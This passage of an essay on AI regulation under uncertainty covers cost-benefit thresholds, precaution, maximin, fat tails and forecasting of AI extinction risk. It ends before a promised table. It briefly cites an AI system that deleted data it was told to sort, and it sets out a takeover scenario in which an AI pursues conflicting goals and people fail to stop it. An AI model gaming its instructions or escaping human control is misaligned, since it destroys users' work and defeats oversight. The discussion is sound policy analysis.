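If a disaster would cause $1 trillion in losses, a rule that costs $1 billion and removes less than 0.1% of the risk would not be worth adopting, even if the disaster were certain without it. Debates about AI tend to focus on the probability of a disaster and the size of the loss, but a rule's value also depends on how much it reduces the risk.

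C must include the benefits of AI that people lose because of the rule, and these may well exceed the cost of complying. Suppose testing costs companies $1 billion a year but also delays new models, so that users lose $9 billion worth of work they would have done with those models. C is then $10 billion, and the threshold rises to 5%. Delaying a medical discovery that would have saved 900 lives, valued at $10 million each, would have the same effect as the lost work. A rule may also bring benefits unrelated to catastrophe, such as better protection against ordinary hacking, and these should be subtracted from C.

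Because C and r depend on the particular rule, no single probability justifies "AI regulation" as a whole. Kaivanto (2025) argues in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* that this is true of precaution in general, since we have to specify a measure before we can say when it is warranted. Here are three invented rules aimed at the same $1 trillion disaster.

| Rule | Yearly cost | Share of risk removed | Threshold | Net benefit if p is 1% |
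| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to report incidents | $20 million | 1% | 0.2% | $80 million |
| Safety testing | $1 billion | 20% | 0.5% | $1 billion |
| Ban on new frontier models | $200 billion | 80% | 25% | −$192 billion |

At a 0.3% chance of disaster, only the reporting duty is worth having. At 1%, the testing rule is worth having too and does far more good, so a legislator would be wrong to stop at the reporting duty just because it has the lowest threshold.

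### What waiting is worth

A legislator can also postpone the decision. If p is 1%, the testing rule prevents an expected loss of $2 billion a year. Waiting a year saves $1 billion but gives up that benefit, so it is worthwhile only if what people learn in that year is worth more than the $1 billion difference.

Legislators would also have to learn something by waiting that they could not have learned with the rule in force. If they can adopt the rule now and repeal it next year, and researchers can continue their studies in the meantime, waiting gains nothing. The case for delay therefore depends on the rule having some effect that nobody can undo.

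Suppose companies must spend $10 billion at the start to comply, cannot get it back, and then have no further costs in the ten years the rule lasts. A study due in a year will show whether the chance of disaster is 10% a year or zero, and experts put one chance in ten on the bad result. That makes p 1% on average, as before. (The sums below ignore interest and treat each year's risk separately.)

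- If the legislature acts now, it gets ten years of protection worth $2 billion each, minus the $10 billion, for a gain of $10 billion.
- If it waits, there is a 90% chance that it never needs the rule. In the remaining 10% of cases, it gets nine years of protection worth $20 billion each, minus the $10 billion. That is $170 billion, or $17 billion once multiplied by the 10% chance.

Waiting wins by $7 billion, because it usually avoids a large expense that would have turned out to be pointless.

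Now suppose developers spend that year releasing open models that the rule would have kept back. Nobody can recall the copies, so by the time the study comes out, the rule can no longer reduce the risk. Waiting is then worth nothing, while acting now is still worth $10 billion.

Economists first worked this out for wilderness. Kaivanto cites Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that leaving a wild area undeveloped has extra value while people are still learning what it is worth, because a government can build later but can't undo the development. Christian Gollier and colleagues found in 2000 that greater scientific uncertainty can justify stricter measures early on, whereas people usually cite uncertainty as a reason to delay. Their result holds only under particular assumptions about how people respond to risk.

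Irreversibility can also be a reason not to regulate. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, notes that greenhouse gases may build up irreversibly, but that a huge investment in clean energy would be just as hard to reverse if some of it proved unnecessary. Similarly, a country that loses its leading AI companies because of a rule may not get them back by repealing it. A legislator should ask whether regulating needlessly or failing to regulate would be harder to reverse, and how much that depends on details of the rule, such as an expiry date.

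### Red, amber and green zones

Kaivanto's model compares the expected cost of a false alarm, (1 − p) × F, with the expected cost of a missed danger, p × M. If the expected cost of a false alarm is far smaller, the regulator should give the technology a red light and intervene immediately. If it is far larger, the technology gets a green light. In between, the light is amber, and the regulator should wait and monitor.

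The reasoning comes from signal detection theory, which deals with how to act on an unreliable test. Suppose harmless technologies score 0 on average and harmful ones score 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If the expected cost of missing a danger equals the expected cost of restricting a harmless technology, the best cutoff is 0.5, and the regulator should intervene against anything that scores higher. If the first cost is 100 times the second, the cutoff falls to about −4.1. More than 99.99% of harmless technologies would score above that, so the test will almost never change the decision and there is no point in waiting for it.

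The width of the amber zone depends on how good the test is. If harmful technologies scored only 0.2 on average, the cutoff would drop to about −3.4 even if the expected harm from a missed danger were only twice that from a false alarm, and nearly everything would again score above it. This is a problem for people who say that governments should wait for test results because tests of AI models are immature. If the tests are that poor, their results should hardly affect the decision, which should depend instead on which mistake is worse. Waiting for better tests could still make sense if they are coming soon and the value of waiting is high enough.

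People who think science can't tell harmful AI from harmless AI at all have no amber zone. Kaivanto concludes that even a small disagreement about the costs of being wrong will split them between those who want to shut AI down and those who want no restrictions.

Regulators can put a technology into the amber zone by keeping the stakes small. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product for a limited time and on a limited scale while the regulator watches. The British medicines regulator opened one for AI medical devices in 2024. Kaivanto does not think this works for general-purpose models, because they have too many possible uses for anyone to list the harms and so estimate the costs. The same problem affects every formula in this section, though it is less severe for a narrow rule aimed at a named harm, such as help with making viruses, than for a decision about a whole model.

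### When nobody knows the probability

Some people think p is so uncertain for AI that a legislator should decide without it. The best-known way to do so is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Maximin is far too cautious as a general rule. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option is worth 7 in the first scenario and 6 in the second, while the other is worth 15 and 5. Someone who follows maximin takes the first option because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. If the first scenario were 99% likely, they would be choosing an expected value of 6.99 over one of 14.9.

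The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed in 2006 that maximin applies only under four conditions:

1. Nobody can know the probabilities, or any estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rules out could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

AI might meet the first and third conditions. People disagree about the fourth. The second is very hard to meet for a strict rule, because a patient with an incurable disease cares a great deal about what AI might achieve beyond a safe minimum. The second condition seems natural in Gardiner's everyday example of buying insurance because the premium is small.

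Tokson (2024), a law professor at the University of Utah, applied maximin to AI in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*. Tokson argued that adopting a rule that reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe is better than waiting until someone can quantify the costs and benefits, and called SB 1047 a small step in the right direction.

But SB 1047 would not have made a catastrophe impossible. The worst outcome with the bill was a catastrophe plus the cost of compliance, which is slightly worse than a catastrophe alone, so someone who followed maximin strictly would have opposed it. The encyclopedia has a similar example about a dying lake. Adding a chemical might save the lake but would harm the animals that drink from it. The worst outcome is to add the chemical and lose the lake anyway, so maximin favours doing nothing. To support a partial remedy, a legislator has to consider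 how much it reduces the probability of disaster, and maximin leaves probabilities out. Tokson also accepted that a rule could be unjustified if the AI benefits it blocked outweighed the harms. That is sensible, but it requires weighing benefits against harms, which maximin was supposed to avoid.

A related rule, minimax regret, works better in the lake example. Under minimax regret, people choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between what they got and the best they could have had. With the testing rule above, a legislator's maximum regret is $1 billion spent for nothing. Without it, the maximum is $999 billion, if the testing rule would have prevented the disaster. So the legislator adopts the testing rule. But the same reasoning supports any rule that costs less than $500 billion a year and might prevent the disaster, however unlikely the disaster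 is.

*There is no core to precaution* argues that no single formula can capture what cautious people do. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, Buchak (2023) makes a more modest proposal that people may give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify, without considering only the worst one. A legislator who gave the disaster double weight would adopt the testing rule when the chance of disaster reached about 0.25% a year, instead of 0.5%. This seems a better way to express caution than maximin, because the legislator has to say how cautious to be and the cost of the rule still counts.

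### Ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) reject cost-benefit analysis for risks of ruin, meaning harm that spreads through the whole system and is permanent. They distinguish ruin from harm that stays local, from which people can recover. A gambler who loses everything, unlike one who loses half, has nothing left to bet and so cannot win the money back.

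Their first argument is that small risks add up when they are repeated. A one-in-10,000 chance of ruin looks acceptable once, but someone who takes it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of ruin, and someone who takes it 30,000 times has a 95% chance. A society that approves each small risk because it is small will eventually be ruined. Their second argument is that permanent harm is infinite because it never ends. Any probability of such harm above zero therefore gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

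The first argument is a good reason to add up risks across models and years. A developer who releases twenty models, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, takes a total risk of about 2%. But the argument does not show that ruin is certain in practice, since the risk may fall as people learn to control it or end when the technology changes.

The second argument can also be used against regulation. If a rule against AI had even a minute chance of leading to human extinction, say by delaying a defence against some other threat, its expected cost would be infinite too. A legislator would then have two infinite costs to compare and no way to choose. Taleb and colleagues partly avoid this problem by applying their principle only to "genuine" risks and treating some others, such as those from nature's ordinary variations, as practically zero. The decision then depends mostly on judging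 which risks are genuine.

They use the principle to call for severe limits on genetically modified crops, but not on nuclear energy, whose harms they consider more limited and better understood. Weitzman, who also took catastrophes very seriously, disagreed about the crops. He thought it very implausible that plants bred for human purposes would overrun wild ones, because countless mutations have already been through natural selection. This is a disagreement about biology, which a decision rule can't settle.

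### Fat tails

Weitzman's own argument starts from what people can't learn from experience, not from infinite harm. Extremes hardly matter for some quantities, such as body weight, because no adult weighs as much as ten average adults. Statisticians say that weight has a thin tail. Wealth has a fat tail, because a single person can own more than billions of others put together.

Suppose a $1 trillion disaster has a 1% chance of happening, which gives it an expected cost of $10 billion, and each disaster ten times as bad is twenty times less likely. A $10 trillion disaster then adds $5 billion to the expected cost, a $100 trillion disaster adds $2.5 billion, and the total never exceeds $20 billion. If each disaster ten times as bad is only five times less likely, the $10 trillion disaster adds $20 billion, the $100 trillion disaster adds $40 billion, and the total grows without limit. The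 expected cost then depends almost entirely on the worst disasters, which people know least about.

Weitzman's "dismal theorem" shows how the second pattern can arise from ignorance. We have a lot of evidence about ordinary outcomes but very little about extreme ones, so an honest analyst has to assign a fair amount of probability to the tail. Under his assumptions about how badly people suffer as they lose everything, the expected harm is then infinite. Capping the worst possible loss makes the expected harm finite, but the answer then depends heavily on where the cap is. Weitzman concluded that anyone who leaves the tail out of a cost-benefit analysis of climate change has the burden of showing that the tail does not matter.

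The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem's assumptions are very strong. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) shows that the theorem needs both a sufficiently fat tail and people who would pay almost anything to avoid the last bit of loss. Such people would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the earth were one in 10²⁰, which no real society would do. Nordhaus also examined falls in the economic output of 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and found that very deep falls were too rare to produce the infinite result unless people were more averse to risk than economists normally observe.

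That is decent evidence against infinite losses from events like those of the past 60 years, but weaker evidence about unprecedented events, which were Weitzman's subject. Nordhaus partly admits this when he ends by urging careful attention to tail events, and he includes "robotic enslavement" among the exotic ones. Weitzman had put "runaway computer systems" on a similar list, though he considered climate change more critical.

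Nordhaus's most useful point for a legislator is that the theorem does not include policies. If nothing could stop the worst asteroid from destroying the earth, that asteroid would be no reason to build a defence that could stop only small ones. The L in the threshold formula should therefore be the loss that the rule can affect. If a rule makes it harder for amateurs to get help with weapons but does nothing about AI systems escaping human control, its supporters can't count human extinction from such an escape among the harms it prevents.

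### When every option is dangerous

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to strong precaution. If a government must prevent anything that threatens health or the environment until someone proves it safe, it can't allow a new technology that might do harm. It can't ban the technology either, because the ban might also do harm, and so might doing nothing. Strong precaution therefore forbids every option. Sunstein thinks people find it helpful only because they notice some of the risks and overlook the rest.

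The objection applies to AI because a ban on frontier models might prevent an engineered pandemic but might also delay the vaccine for a natural one. Applying a precautionary principle to only one of these risks is biased, and applying it to both without weighing them gives regulators no way to decide on the ban.

Sunstein's point is a convincing reply to the strongest versions of precaution, and it is also an argument for using a threshold that includes both kinds of mistake. Defenders of strong precaution can answer that it should apply only to realistic threats above a certain size. That restriction helps only when just one of the options carries such a threat.

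The rule itself can also create risks. Kaivanto gives the example of the gases that replaced CFCs. Some were toxic to laboratory animals. Some cost many times as much as CFCs, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. The replacements also added to global warming. The phase-out was still worth it, but a fair calculation has to include these harms.

In the formula, any new risk of the same disaster that a rule creates reduces r, and any risk of some other harm increases C. Suppose the testing rule removes 20% of the risk but also drives some developers to countries with weaker safeguards, which adds back 15%. The net reduction is 5%, so the threshold rises from 0.5% to 2% a year. If the developers' move added back 25%, the rule would make a disaster more likely, and a higher p would strengthen the case against it.

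### Tiny chances of vast losses

With a large enough L, almost any probability will exceed the threshold. If the lives of 8 billion people are valued at $10 million each, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, not counting future generations. A $1 billion rule that removes 20% of the risk is then worth having if the chance of extinction is above roughly one in 16 million a year. Nobody can measure a probability that small. People can also imagine many disasters at least that likely, and a government that paid to prevent them all would have no money for anything else.

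One answer is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff. Weitzman objects that such cutoffs are arbitrary and that a small, uncertain probability is still not zero. Kaivanto adds that it is a mistake to consider a probability without the consequences that go with it. Another answer is to cap L, as Nordhaus suggests when he says that societies tolerate a tiny chance of complete ruin if preventing it would be extremely expensive. That fits how people behave, but it doesn't settle where the cap should be, and many people would object to any cap on the value of human survival.

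Looking at r may be more practical. At one in 16 million, the case for the rule depends on a guess that it lowers rather than raises the risk of extinction. If there is no evidence either way, r is as likely to be −20% as 20%, so the expected benefit is zero however large L is. A supporter therefore has to explain how the disaster would happen and at which step the rule would interrupt it. That is possible for some AI risks, such as the theft of a dangerous model, but much harder for a disaster that nobody can describe.

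## Estimating the chance of a disaster that has never happened

A legislator can use a decision threshold only with at least a rough estimate of the probability to compare with it. Insurers estimate probabilities by counting past accidents, but there have been no AI catastrophes so far. Many people find that record reassuring. How much it should reassure them depends on how long it is and how much the technology changed during that time.

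### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a machine has the same chance p of failing each time someone uses it, and one use does not affect the next. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly ask how high p could be before such a run would be surprising, in the sense of happening less than 5% of the time. To find out, they solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so when n is large the answer is roughly

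p = 3 / n

If 300 patients have taken a drug without a fatal reaction, the drug could still kill as many as 1 in 100 people who take it.

The space shuttles had flown safely 24 times when Challenger broke up in January 1986. The formula gives an upper limit of 3/24, or 12.5%, and the exact figure is just under 12%, so the record was compatible with losing almost one flight in eight. NASA managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped to investigate the accident, found that working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Flight records could not have settled the disagreement, because ruling out even the engineers' figure would have taken about 300 flights without a loss, and supporting the managers' figure would have taken 300,000. The shuttles retired in 2011 after two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

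The engineers had better evidence than the number of safe landings. They had taken apart boosters from earlier flights that counted as successes and found that hot gas had damaged the rubber seals, the part that later failed on Challenger.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and there has been no AI catastrophe in the four years since. With so few trials, 3/n is too rough, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of about 53% a year. The actual risk may be far lower, but four years without a catastrophe can't rule out a risk that high on their own. The hypothetical testing rule above was worth having if the chance of disaster exceeded 0.5% a year, and ruling out a risk of that size would take about 600 years without a catastrophe.

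Four years without a disaster also do little to help us choose between moderate estimates of the annual risk. The chance of four such years is 96% if the annual risk is 1%, and 99.96% if it is 0.01%. Someone who considered those two risks equally likely in 2022 should now put a 51% probability on the lower one. The record is stronger evidence against an annual risk of 50%, which would have given only a 6% chance of four years without a disaster.

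Counting conversations instead of years doesn't help either. Billions of harmless conversations make the upper bound on the risk from each one tiny, but people will have billions more. Whatever the unit, n trials without a disaster still leave open a chance of up to 95% that one will happen in the next n.

### When the trials keep changing

This arithmetic holds only if the next trial resembles the earlier ones. Challenger took off on a much colder morning than any shuttle before it, and the cold stiffened its seals, so the twenty-four earlier launches were poor evidence of the risk it faced.

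AI models change far more than shuttles did. If a chatbot from 2022 could not have helped anyone make a weapon, the fact that it caused no disaster is not evidence that its safeguards worked. The years since 2022 cover both weak and strong models, used at first by a few people and later by more than a billion, so they are not repeated trials of one thing. These changes could raise or lower the risk. If safeguards improve faster than capabilities, the real risk is falling and the bound is too pessimistic.

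A long record of smaller events is a poor guide to the chance of a far larger one. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over about 50 years. Attacks become rarer in a regular way as death tolls rise, and extending that trend to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this number seriously. The attacks in the data killed from a few people to a few thousand, and the trend would have to hold for death tolls millions of times larger. A very slight bend in the trend would lower the estimate a thousandfold or more. A similar count of deaths from AI would be even less useful, because it would describe present systems and the fear is mainly about future ones.

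### Narayanan and Kapoor on extinction forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor base their objection that AI extinction estimates are "not meaningful" on how any forecaster could convince a sceptic. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* recognises three ways to do it: counting similar past events, calculating from a reliable theory, or asking for trust because of a good record.

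A forecaster who counts past events needs a reference class, a set of events similar enough to the one in question. Car insurers have many to choose from, and their estimates might differ by 20% depending on which drivers they count. Choosing one is harder in politics. In 2015 a forecaster could have treated Greece's possible exit from the euro as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency, and each choice would have given a different estimate. The reference classes people have suggested for AI include the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

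There is also no theory for calculating the chance of an AI disaster, as there is for asteroid impacts. The nearest equivalent is a set of estimates of how much computing power a human-level system would need, based on guesses about the brain. Even if those guesses are right, the estimates don't cover whether people could control such a system.

The remaining option is to trust forecasters who have done well before. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that no practical track record could show who is good at predicting rare events. Forecasters F and G each predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a probability 10,000 times too high.

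Contests score forecasters with formulas such as the Brier score, which penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. When a one-in-a-million event doesn't happen, G's 1% forecast receives a penalty of 0.01², or 0.0001, which is hard to notice among the much larger penalties on ordinary questions. The organisers would need about a trillion forecasts from each forecaster to have a 95% chance of seeing F outscore G. They would need about 100 million under the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened.

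These numbers depend heavily on the set-up. F and G answer different questions, so luck affects their scores far more than the small difference in skill, and only about one question in a hundred concerns an event rare enough to tell them apart. Roughly 100,000 questions would be enough if they answered the same ones, and roughly 1,000 if all the questions were about events with a true probability below 1%. The 3/n rule gives a similar quick check. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, none of which happens, has probably been rating them too high.

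A well-designed contest could therefore expose people who exaggerate the chance of rare events in general. It would not show who is right about AI, since someone with an excellent record on floods and coups may have no special insight into machines that don't yet exist. This part of the argument seems to me to justify low confidence in the forecasts, but not ignoring them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the published numbers are probably too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in AI safety circles a high estimate can be a sign of commitment. Forecasters judged by the logarithmic score also have a reason to round up, because they get an infinite penalty if they give zero to something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor don't discuss why the numbers might be too low, and a legislator who corrects for errors in only one direction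 will end up with a biased estimate.

### The 2022 tournament

Narayanan and Kapoor regard the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament as the best exercise of its kind. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either specialists in threats such as AI and nuclear war or "superforecasters", generalists with strong records on short-term questions. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they considered 59 questions alone, then debated them in groups, with specialists and superforecasters kept separate. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

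A forecasting tournament can't reward people for correctly predicting human extinction, because no one would be alive to receive the prize. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the tournament's organisers mostly rewarded arguments that persuaded other participants, forecasts of smaller events on the way to a disaster, and correct guesses about what others would forecast.

These were the estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

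| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest quarter gave at most | 0.25% | almost 0% |
| Median | 3% | 0.38% |
| Highest quarter gave at least | 12% | 1% |

Four months of discussion did little to bring the groups' views closer together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

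The experts were not a random sample. Beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers pointed out that about 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, against 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. But a much broader group gave similar answers. In a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers, the median chance of extinction or something like it was 5% on three versions of the question and 10% on a fourth, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. (Researchers who worry about AI may have been likelier to reply.)

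How a question is asked can affect the estimate more than who answers it. The organisers also asked 912 American college graduates, whose median estimate for AI extinction was 2%. They then gave people from the same sample some examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in the blank in "1 in X". As titotal recounts, the median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. An estimate that depends so much on the form of the question can hardly be treated as a measurement of the risk, though superforecasters are more used to small probabilities and may be less easily swayed.

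The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the debate for longer discussions. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring their estimates closer. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap by about one percentage point.

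### How the forecasters have done since

By 2025 some of the short-term questions had answers. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
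| Score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress, especially the superforecasters. But both had been too optimistic about clean hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended current trends.

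Narayanan and Kapoor argued that if we trust any of the extinction estimates, we should trust the forecasting specialists over the AI specialists. The results make that advice look doubtful for AI. The superforecasters' low estimate also depended partly on their expectation of slow progress. When the organisers told them to assume that very powerful AI would arrive by 2070, their estimate of extinction risk by 2100 more than quadrupled. Still, forecasters who misjudge the speed of AI progress could be right about its danger. The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

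Newer forecasts come from a standing panel of 339 experts set up by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. (Narayanan is a co-author, which is consistent with his view that forecasts of AI milestones can be useful.) In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for two imagined futures. In 2030, AI is a capable assistant in the slow future and can match or beat the best people at both mental and physical tasks in the rapid one.

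| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Without either assumption, the experts' figures were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. They thought a smaller disaster was much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

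Superforecasters have also moved towards the experts on how much AI will matter. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, panel members rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

Some panel members gave low estimates because they expected smaller disasters to push governments into requiring protection before a large one, so their forecasts already assume regulation. A legislator who cited such an estimate as a reason not to regulate would remove one of the reasons it was low. Astronomers avoid this problem because they can calculate how often asteroids would hit the earth if nobody intervened. It is much harder to say what AI development would look like with no effort at safety,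 because companies also have commercial reasons to make products that follow instructions.

### Are rough numbers better than none?

AI specialists now state their estimates in public. Amodei has put the chance of extinction at 25% within a few decades, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts it above 10% within the next decade. Harford compares giving such estimates to making up a number. Other specialists avoid numbers, such as the researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

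Defenders of probabilities argue that such phrases are worse, because "meaningful" could describe 1% or 30%, and a legislator with a threshold in mind can't tell which. The psychologist Barbara Mellers told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which wants early warning of mass atrocities, that political forecasts become less accurate when forecasters replace their numbers with phrases. One of her co-authors added that the benefit of precise numbers was especially large for very rare events.

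People can also misread probability estimates. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her view techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for an estimate about a thousand times lower.

Numbers also let people see when a forecast changes. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the crowd's estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% at the end of January and 70% on 11 February. The invasion began on 24 February. In the same weeks, newspaper commentators contradicted one another. This is a good example of forecasting without an obvious reference class, but the forecasters had satellite pictures of troops at the border and found out within months whether they were right. Forecasters of AI extinction have no comparable evidence and can't check their estimates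 as quickly.

Tokson instead replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that a forecaster with no precedent for the whole disaster may have precedents for its parts. AI already beats people in narrow fields such as chess. Some AI systems have pursued goals their makers did not intend, like one that was told to sort data quickly and deleted it instead. People have driven many less capable species to extinction. Tokson proposes estimating the probability of each part and multiplying the probabilities together. Here is how an imaginary sceptic and an imaginary worrier might do it.

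| Step, assuming the earlier ones have happened | Sceptic | Worrier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone builds AI more capable than people | 20% | 90% |
| It pursues goals that conflict with human interests | 5% | 50% |
| People fail to stop it and die out | 1% | 50% |
| All three | 0.01% | 22.5% |

Their answers differ by a factor of more than 2,000, although they never differ by more than a factor of 50 on a single step, because errors multiply along with the probabilities. Forecasters can also easily forget that the probability of each step should assume the earlier steps have happened. titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump, who went on to win the Republican nomination, a 2% chance of winning it, by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. But a candidate who has survived three stages has shown some strength, and probably has a better than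 50% chance of surviving the fourth.

Multiplying components therefore doesn't give a reliable total, but it helps to find where people disagree. The sceptic and the worrier above differ most about whether people could stop a hostile AI, so they should look for evidence on that. Separating the steps also lets a legislator see which one a proposed rule would affect.

A legislator who sets aside every estimate as unreliable and votes against a rule is still acting as if the probability were below the threshold, and there is no evidence for that either. Suppose two experts put the risk at 0.01% and 2% a year, and the legislator has no idea which is right. Giving them equal weight produces an average of about 1%, a hundred times the lower estimate. Doubt about the higher estimate therefore halves the risk the legislator should assume, but does not bring it close to zero.

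Ignorance doesn't justify a high number either. titotal imagines someone who knows nothing about volcanoes and, out of modesty, gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Geologists put the chance at about 1 in 14,000. An average of people's estimates is also easy to manipulate, because anyone can raise it by naming a large enough number. Estimates deserve weight only if the people who made them can explain how they reached them.

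### Belief and plausibility

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes reporting two numbers, belief and plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

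Lohn's example is a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

- Belief in a star is 1/6, because you know of one side with a star.
- Plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides certainly have no star.
- Probability might be 1/3, if you assume that the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen.

The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes entirely from ignorance, and it would disappear if you turned the die over. An expert on AI could likewise divide a total of 1 into evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. Lohn calls this a triplet and converts it into a probability by dividing the evidence for a catastrophe by the sum of the evidence for and against. Very different triplets can therefore give the same probability.

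| Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

An expert with the first triplet knows the subject thoroughly and thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, while an expert with the second knows almost nothing and can't rule it out. Both would answer "25%" if a legislator asked for a probability, but only the second expert's view gives the legislator a reason to pay for research.

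The method can also show where two groups disagree. Lohn takes the worried and sceptical groups from the institute's follow-up study, using figures of 25% and 0.1% for the chance of a catastrophe. Both groups could have the same Belief of 0.0005. The sceptics would then see strong evidence against a catastrophe (0.4995), and the worried group would see hardly any (0.0015). In that case they should discuss what, if anything, shows that AI is safe, rather than more evidence of danger. Nobody asked the participants questions that would show whether they thought this way.

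The conversion to a probability is the weakest part of the proposal. It assumes the unknown evidence would divide the same way as the known evidence. If we split the ignorance in the second triplet evenly, the probability is 50%, not 25%. And an expert with slight evidence for a catastrophe and none against it would get a probability of 100%.

Combining experts' estimates is also difficult. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If they assign the remaining 85% and 80% to ignorance, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80), or 32%. If they assign the remainder to no catastrophe instead, it is 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. These figures assume that the experts have independent evidence, but AI experts often read the same papers. Lohn accepts that the methods can give strange and conflicting results,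 and that the inputs are as subjective as any probability.

The practical advice doesn't depend on the arithmetic. Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the disaster will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. They need both answers because a government that acted only on Belief would be following Kehoe, who wanted evidence of an actual hazard before anyone restricted leaded petrol. If it acted only on Plausibility, it would be following Henderson and would have to restrict nearly every technology that nobody has studied.

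### Deciding with a range

Experts may give a legislator a range instead of a single number, but a range is often enough. Suppose credible estimates of the yearly chance of the $1 trillion disaster run from 0.3% to 3%. Here is the yearly net benefit of the three invented rules at each end of that range.

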